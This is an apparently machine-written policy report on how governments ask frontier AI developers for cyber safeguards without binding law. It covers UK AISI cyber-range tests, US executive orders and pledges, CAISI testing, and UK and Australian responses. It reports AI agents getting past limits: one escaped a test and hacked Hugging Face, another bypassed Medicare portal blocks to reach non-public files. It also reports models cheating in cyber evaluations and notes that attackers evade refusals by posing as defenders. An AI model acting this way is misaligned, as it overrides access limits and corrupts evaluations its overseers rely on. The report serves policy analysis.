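# What governments expect of cyber safeguards on frontier AI models where no specific law requires them

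## Hacking-capable AI models and the law that applies to them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The newest can find flaws in software and break into simulated company networks without human help, and governments have begun to ask developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to limit that ability. Most countries have no statute that specifies the limits. Officials instead say what they want through testing agreements, executive orders, letters and public pledges, and sometimes threaten to use another legal power. Most of the examples come from the United States because it built its 2026 framework around hacking ability.

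### What the models can do

Cyber capability means a model's ability to find software flaws, write working exploits or carry out an intrusion, for attack or defence. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. In an intrusion, the attacker combines such steps to map a network, gain access to one machine, move from there to others and finally take administrator control. This work used to take training, but RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how AI agents, meaning models that run commands and work through a task on their own, now write and run the necessary scripts on demand. In RAND's tests, one model built on the progress that a different model had made against a target, which saved time and money.

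Defenders need the same skill. A programmer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often writes an exploit to prove that the flaw matters. Companies also hire testers to attack their own networks. These testers have permission, but that is hard to tell from the text of a request to a model, so a developer who blocks every question about exploits also blocks people who would have patched the flaws. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Mozilla and the security company Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and patch vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them. The paper suggests that a few weeks' head start might have been all such defenders needed.

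A safeguard, or guardrail, is a technical or organisational measure that makes a model's cyber capability less likely to cause harm. One common kind is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Under trusted access, a developer gives the stronger cyber functions only to vetted users. Containment keeps a model from reaching systems it is not authorised to access. These safeguards work only while the developer controls the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the safeguards.

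Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not far behind closed frontier models. In summer 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays this narrow, a safeguard on a closed model gives defenders months rather than years to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

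### What the UK tests measured

AISI, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models with their developers' consent. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it tested more than 30 systems in its first two years. AISI's results are among the most detailed public measurements of cyber capability.

For some years AISI relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack needs dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

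AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* appeared in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced the model. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. A month later, AISI had results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, though the earlier version had never solved it.

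These results are against an easy target. The model started with access to the network, no defender was watching, and it was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so shortcuts may have contributed to some of the successes.

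AISI measures the pace of change with a separate set of short, self-contained tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would take. Just over a third of the estimates come from timing experts on the tasks, and the rest are experts' guesses. AISI uses a model's results to estimate its 80% time horizon, which is how long an expert would need for tasks the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is the starting horizon multiplied by 2^(*t*/*d*).

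In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first estimate implies growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the second by a factor of about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above what either estimate predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

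The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is dropped from the data. Figures from METR, a non-profit that runs similar measurements on software engineering, imply 4.2 months. The results are much less reliable for the longest tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer show the limit of its ability.

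The answer also depends on how much computing the tester allows. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) to keep results comparable over time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the cap to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A government that sets a threshold for cyber capability therefore also has to set a token limit for the tests, because the same model can fall above or below the threshold depending on that limit.

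AISI responded to the complaint about easy targets with a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

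This result also has substantial caveats. AISI ran the models with their safeguards switched off, so the test shows what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits: nobody was on duty to respond to the attack, one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a router error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he also noted, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

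### The law that already applies

Even without a regulation specific to these models, US developers are subject to many general laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer intentionally without authorisation, and a customer who uses a model to do so commits the same offence as one who types the commands by hand. The developer who sold access to the model has usually not entered the computer. If a model breaks into a stranger's server during a test that went wrong, the statute is hard to apply because the offence depends on what a person intended.

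Other laws apply more directly to developers. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export specified technology. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that advertises a safeguard it does not operate runs a legal risk. Contracts also bind developers, but only to the terms they agreed with their customers, including government agencies that buy their models.

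No US federal statute specifies what share of dangerous requests a classifier must catch, who may use a model without a classifier, or how a developer must isolate a model during testing. California and the European Union go somewhat further by requiring the largest developers to assess and reduce severe risks, including cyberattacks.

In this report, law means rules that a court or an agency can enforce against the developer. Soft law consists of pledges, guidance, standards and agreements that set norms but can't be enforced directly in court. An expectation is any conduct that a government asks of developers without a legal rule requiring it. Officials may put an expectation into soft law, for instance by inviting companies to sign a pledge, or they may voice it in a phone call and never write it down. An executive order may or may not be law for a developer, because it directs federal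 agencies and creates duties for private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that power.

### From reporting duties to requests

The first US attempt at rules for frontier models was an order of this kind. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It covered "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One of its three examples was a model that enables powerful offensive cyber operations by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically. A model that could do this met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop customers from using the ability.

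The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require developers to report their training activities and how they protected them, who owned and held the model weights and how they secured those, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Until the government issued guidance on red-team tests, the reports had to include the results of any that the company had run on discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Under an interim threshold, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological data.

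These were reporting duties. Section 4.2, which created them, required a company to describe the measures it had taken to meet safety objectives but set no minimum for those measures. A developer with weak cyber safeguards could have complied in full by describing them accurately. So even when federal rules on frontier models were at their strongest, developers chose their own safeguards.

The arrangement also had no statute of its own to protect it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes the result as free rein for companies to innovate without restriction. That is a fair description of federal policy on safeguards at the time, but it overstates the freedom companies had under the law in general, for the reasons above. The administration's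 AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused on removing regulatory obstacles and building infrastructure. It also listed cyberattacks among the national-security risks of the most powerful systems, and assigned the evaluation of those risks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. CAISI was to work with the developers, who had no new duty to take part.

Attitudes changed in April 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from public release and gave selected technology and security companies access through its Project Glasswing programme. CMS pointed out that Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its product sound formidable, but thought it naive to dismiss the warning when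 AISI's tests supported part of it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* records a better argument from sceptics than the one about publicity. They observed that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about the underlying capability, because one would also expect a quiet launch if GPT-5.5's safeguards were working or if attackers needed longer to put the model to use.

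In Washington, published test scores seem to have mattered less than what companies told officials. Major firms with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who work on technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, trace the shift to those warnings. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system modelled on drug approval, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before release. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and a leading opponent of regulation, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side".

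The government's next steps were erratic. In early June, after resistance from figures close to Silicon Valley, the White House settled for Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the public release of OpenAI's newest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins complain that the standards were unknown and the legal authority contested, and they suspect that a company's good relations with the government counted at least as much as the substance of its safety work. They wanted Congress to legislate eventually, but in July they judged that a major AI bill was unlikely to pass in 2026. For cyber risks, they recommended starting with voluntary reviews by CAISI.

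## How governments tell developers what they expect

A voluntary review by CAISI is one way a government can ask for safeguards that no law requires. Officials also give speeches, meet executives in private, write letters, publish technical guidance, collect public pledges, instruct their own agencies and set terms for suppliers. These requests range from precise specifications to general appeals for care. A developer that refuses may face no consequences, or it may lose a government contract.

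### Speeches, private meetings and letters

The simplest channel is a public statement. In a speech on 12 October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers to investigate unexpected behaviour in their models. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, he added, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This is a strong demand, but it leaves unclear what level of control is adequate and who decides.

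Ministers can be just as vague about promises companies have already made. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, answered a parliamentary question about how the government would get companies to honour their safety commitments from the Seoul summit. She replied, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She added that AISI was in discussions with all major developers, and mentioned no penalty.

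Officials can be more precise in private because neither side has to publish anything. The leaders of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House in May 2023, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Two months later those three companies signed public commitments. The meeting probably helped lead to the commitments, but its timing alone does not show what Harris asked for.

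In September 2026 journalists reported that the White House had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers pending a US review (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The public knows of this request only from the press. Outsiders usually cannot find out what officials ask for in such conversations, or what they threaten if a company refuses.

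Letters leave a better record. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what companies have to report after such an incident and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. She set a deadline of 18 September and said she intended to publish the reply.

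Onwurah, who was writing to a minister, has no power to impose safeguards on a developer. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, has licensing powers. It can send a single company what lawyers call an is-informed letter, telling it that specified exports need a licence, and the company then breaks the law if it exports without one.

### The 2023 White House commitments

A government can ask companies to sign a pledge to meet its expectations. Seven companies signed the first set of US commitments in July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

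The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. In the first, companies agreed to red-team their models with both their own staff and outside experts. They promised to give significant attention to cyber capabilities, which the text describes as the ways a system can help someone discover vulnerabilities, exploit them or use them in an operation. The text adds that such capabilities could also be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system", so the companies promised to measure hacking ability but did not promise to remove it. They also agreed to examine how models use tools and whether they can control physical systems or copy themselves.

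Several of the other commitments affect cyber risk too:

- Companies would work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
- They would protect unreleased model weights by limiting access to staff who need it, watching for insider threats and storing the weights securely.
- They would offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses in a model.
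- They would publish reports on significant new models, including the results of safety tests, unless disclosing a dangerous capability would be irresponsible.

These promises have large gaps. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) points out that the companies did not commit to a common set of tests or benchmarks. They also did not promise to hold back a model that did badly on tests. The red-teaming commitment covers major public releases, so a company could run a powerful model internally for months without red-teaming it. The commitment on weights covers only unreleased ones, so a company could still publish the weights of any model. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than any model on the market in July 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

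The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such rules, so the commitments arguably still apply, although a company might argue that Californian and EU law now covers some of these issues. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, but attached no penalty for refusing to sign or for breaking them.

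### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In 2023 companies agreed to look for dangers but did not commit to stopping if they found one. The British and South Korean governments secured that commitment at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The signatories included the large US developers, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

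Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The company would use the framework to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless reduced. It would also explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples, and describe the safeguards that would keep its models below them. A threshold can refer to what a model can do, to an estimate of risk or to the safeguards in place, as long as someone can check whether a model has crossed it. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

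This is much stricter than any promise in the 2023 text. However, each company sets its own thresholds and needs to take input from its government only "as appropriate". The commitments mention cybersecurity only as a way to protect model weights, and they do not name hacking as a severe risk.

The companies had to supply the cyber content themselves, and many did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies by December 2025. METR first compared such policies in August 2024, and all of those it studied used capability thresholds, such as thresholds for a model's potential to facilitate cyberattacks.

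The signatories also agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments. They could leave out details that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society of publishing them. They would share more with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where each company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the United States. The British government had helped to organise the pledge but gained no special claim to these companies' information.

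### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

Technical guidance is the most detailed of the channels, and it often begins with an order to an agency. Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for red-teaming dual-use foundation models. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was given the job and produced NIST AI 800-1. The second draft is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

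The draft's seven objectives begin with identifying possible misuse before training a model and end with disclosing how the company manages the risk. An appendix applies them to hacking. Under the appendix, developers should first decide which attackers they are worried about, because a criminal gang and a state intelligence service would use the same model differently. They should then consider whether the model could do work that takes attackers a long time (automation), make each attack more likely to succeed (attainment), or let people without training carry out attacks (accessibility).

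The institute gives an example of how to turn this into a number. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. The same attack now takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If current attacks of this kind cause harm *B* each year, the model raises the total to 1.25*B*, adding 0.25*B*. This assumes harm rises in proportion to the number of attacks. The institute warns that harm may rise more slowly, because the additional targets are harder to break into, or faster, because quicker attacks attract more attackers.

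The institute advises testers to give a model the tools a human expert would have, such as a debugger, and to try to get the best performance out of it. It says they may also record what each test costs, to estimate what an attacker would be willing to spend. Recording the cost partly addresses the problem that a model's score depends on its token limit, although the institute does not say what the limit should be.

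On safeguards, the institute is frank about how little a refusal can achieve. An attacker can pose as a programmer who wants to fix a flaw, or split a malicious job into harmless-looking requests. The draft therefore suggests several other measures:

- Developers can require user accounts and watch for signs of misuse over longer periods.
- They can release a highly capable model in stages, giving verified organisations time to find and fix flaws before unverified users get access.
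- They should check whether their own security would keep out the attackers they are worried about, possibly including foreign states.

Anthropic took the second of these measures 15 months later with Project Glasswing, whether or not the draft prompted it. The institute also foresaw that a head start would help only the defenders who could use it, because many organisations are slow to install patches and some old systems can no longer receive them.

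The draft's strongest recommendation is that a developer relying on a model's confidentiality to prevent misuse should develop the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft. If that risk rises, the developer should adjust or halt further work until the risk is under control. Like the rest of the draft, this recommendation is voluntary, and developers may substitute other practices where they think the suggested ones do not fit.

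The status of the guidance is also weak. NIST invited comments on the second draft of its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* until 15 March 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version since. The order that called for the guidance was no longer in force by that deadline. A developer can still follow the advice but cannot claim to comply with a finished US standard.

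### Testing agreements, agency orders and supplier terms

Under a testing agreement, a developer gives a model, usually before release, to government scientists, who tell the developer what they find. The government's requests can be very specific because they concern one model, but most of the exchange stays private. In the United States, CAISI does this testing. Rosen and Covino note in *After Mythos* that CAISI lacks statutory authority and that its agreements seem to cover only models that companies plan to release publicly. If so, a company can keep its most capable internal model out of the tests without breaking any agreement.

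A president can also issue public instructions to federal agencies. Executive Order 14409, for example, set up the voluntary process for sharing models before release. Agencies must follow the order, but developers can choose whether to take part.

Governments can also set conditions as customers. Australia's Department of Home Affairs held a briefing in late 2025 for 80 technology suppliers about a new AI advisory and two directions under the government's protective security rules. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among those attending, according to iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies*. A supplier that rejects such terms may lose government business, but the terms do not normally apply to its sales to other customers.

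Some government deals with developers include no such conditions. In 2025 the UK signed a memorandum with OpenAI on using its models in areas such as justice, security and education. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* found no metrics in the memorandum for judging success, and quoted the document's description of itself as "voluntary, not legally binding".

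### The United Kingdom: access without a statute

The UK has no statute on frontier AI, so it depends heavily on AISI's testing agreements. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had found many vulnerabilities in models, and that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed them before release (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is the government's account of its own success, but it describes a direct way to improve safeguards, where testers show a company a particular weakness and the company fixes it. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

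By September this access looked less secure. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with Prime Minister Andy Burnham in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safer, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In a letter that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

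Accounts of the reason differ. The Indian Express mentions reports of a White House request, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the US. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. If either account is right, the British and US governments had conflicting expectations of Anthropic, and the company followed those of the US.

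In his October speech, Narayan said AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The UK can threaten legislation, and ministers have become more willing to mention it. When an MP asked in April 2026 about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, Narayan replied that the rules for nearly all AI should apply where people use it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After the summer's hacking incidents, he told Reuters that the government would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

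No bill on frontier models followed in the autumn. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on 8 September that the government would not support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI but was exploring narrower national security measures. Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, noted that he had announced "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

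### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws instead. It gave an AI Safety Institute A$30 million but only an advisory role, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The law firm Bird & Bird told clients to expect closer scrutiny from regulators but no new legal duties.

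On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried to get information from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the blocks and opened files that were not public (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

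Accounts of the incident's extent differ. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports breaches of at least four government websites. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that the agent's dealings with three other sites appeared entirely normal and involved only public information.

The delay in reporting the breach caused more political trouble than the files did. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred. It sent the notice to what Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* calls a low-level public email inbox. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before that email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to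 Altman.

OpenAI had no legal duty to report any sooner. New Australian laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains that AI companies could decide whether to disclose breaches caused by their own agents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring such reports. Developers that have already reported such breaches would lose little from such a law, which would also bind their competitors.

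In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. It plans mandatory safety and security standards, a regulator that can test models independently and impose significant penalties, and deadlines for reporting harm caused by AI. Companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties. Officials will also consider making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent a model from breaking the law. Most of this still needs legislation, which the government plans to introduce in 2027.

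Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law. But the police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether a court would have found an offence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that Australia would prosecute humans who did such hacking. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants criminal law to account for the actions of AI systems, so that people cannot avoid responsibility by claiming they did not know what the computer would do.

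Australia also sought support abroad. On 21 September it joined Singapore and more than 20 other countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Japan, Canada and Singapore had earlier joined Australia, the UK, the US and others in signing *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). India did not sign the leaders' declaration. The signatories affirm their dedication to international cooperation on AI, which is much less specific than what the companies promised at the same summit.

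### Advice to banks and network owners

Governments direct some of their statements about hacking-capable models at potential victims. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Federal Reserve Chair Jay Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an urgent meeting of bank leaders to discuss what the model could mean for financial stability. Ball cites the meeting in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* as evidence that the US government took the model's abilities seriously. The meeting does not show that the government asked Anthropic to do anything. The Federal Reserve also supervises banks, so its advice has legal weight for them that it would not have for a model developer.

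The same distinction applies in the UK. Much of Narayan's speech was about the government's own computers, where a monitoring service has helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. He also promised amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. Polo warned that the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and leave out the companies whose models caused the harm. In July 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee about frontier models, and the committee published the letter as *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026).

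Governments have good reason to talk to network owners. Burke said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a vulnerability after it was detected, and now take about 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, no safeguard on a model can make up for slow patching. But governments can do much of this work with network owners without asking developers for anything.

### The channels compared

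| Channel | Who speaks | How specific and how public | What follows a refusal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Ministers and heads of government | Public, usually vague | Criticism, and perhaps a bill later | Narayan's speech, October 2026 |
| Private meeting or request | Senior officials | Can be precise, but outsiders rarely learn the details | Usually unknown to the public | Reported White House request to withhold models from British testers |
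| Letter | Legislators, ministers or agencies | Specific, sometimes published | Depends on the sender's legal powers | Onwurah's letter to Narayan, September 2026 |
| Technical guidance | Standards bodies and testing institutes | Public and very detailed | No penalty | NIST AI 800-1, second draft |
| Public pledge | Governments organise it and companies sign | Public, with broad aims and few agreed tests | No penalty in the text | White House commitments, 2023; Seoul commitments, 2024 |
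| Testing agreement | Government testing institutes | Specific to one model, mostly private | The government cannot test the model | AISI's access to Mythos before release |
| Order to agencies | A president or government | Public, binding only on the agencies | No direct penalty for the developer | Executive Order 14409 |
| Procurement terms | Departments that buy technology | Specific, partly public | Possible loss of government sales | Australian briefing for 80 suppliers |

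## Government testing before release

A US developer can submit an unreleased model to the government in two ways. CAISI has testing agreements with individual companies, and since August 2026 a voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 has covered models that are especially good at hacking. Different officials run each one, and a company can decline both.

### CAISI's agreements with five companies

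MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to August 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two earlier ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says every major US frontier developer now takes part. That claim leaves out Meta, which signed the White House commitments in 2023.

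The companies give CAISI access to models before the public can use them, and CAISI can test the models again after release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model with its safeguards on may refuse to write an exploit that it could write, so testing only that version would understate what someone could do after stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards.

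However, testers cannot use the stripped-down version to judge how well the safeguards work. They need the version that customers will use. Microsoft expects both kinds of test. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that the joint work would include assessing safeguards. NIST's announcement is mostly about measuring capabilities and risks.

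Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which would let the government try a model on secret targets or attack methods.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many concerned hacking, and CAISI also tests for biological and chemical weapons risks. Rosen and Covino questioned whether the agreements cover models that a company never plans to release. The evaluations do not settle that question, because the companies may have planned to release all the unreleased models later.

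When CAISI finds a problem, it tells the company, which decides what to do. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI cannot fine a developer or delay a release, because Congress has never given it powers or even a permanent legal existence. Lawmakers had drafted bills to do so, but none had passed as of May, according to Tom's Hardware. The executive branch was therefore able to change the agency's name, leadership and tasks in 2026 without asking Congress, and it can do so again.

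### Turnover and silence at CAISI

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

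The agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has also stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story of 8 November 2026 carried by ABC News. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports on AI systems had stopped. The agency gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AISI's budget. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the agency more money and support.

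Control over the agency also seems to be shifting. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. Two former government officials then told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the agency more influence and money. Both could happen, and as long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether anyone has changed its findings.

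### The threshold in Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave three cabinet members 60 days, until 1 August, to design a procedure for testing models with strong cyber capability:

- the Secretary of the Treasury
- the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA)
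- the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

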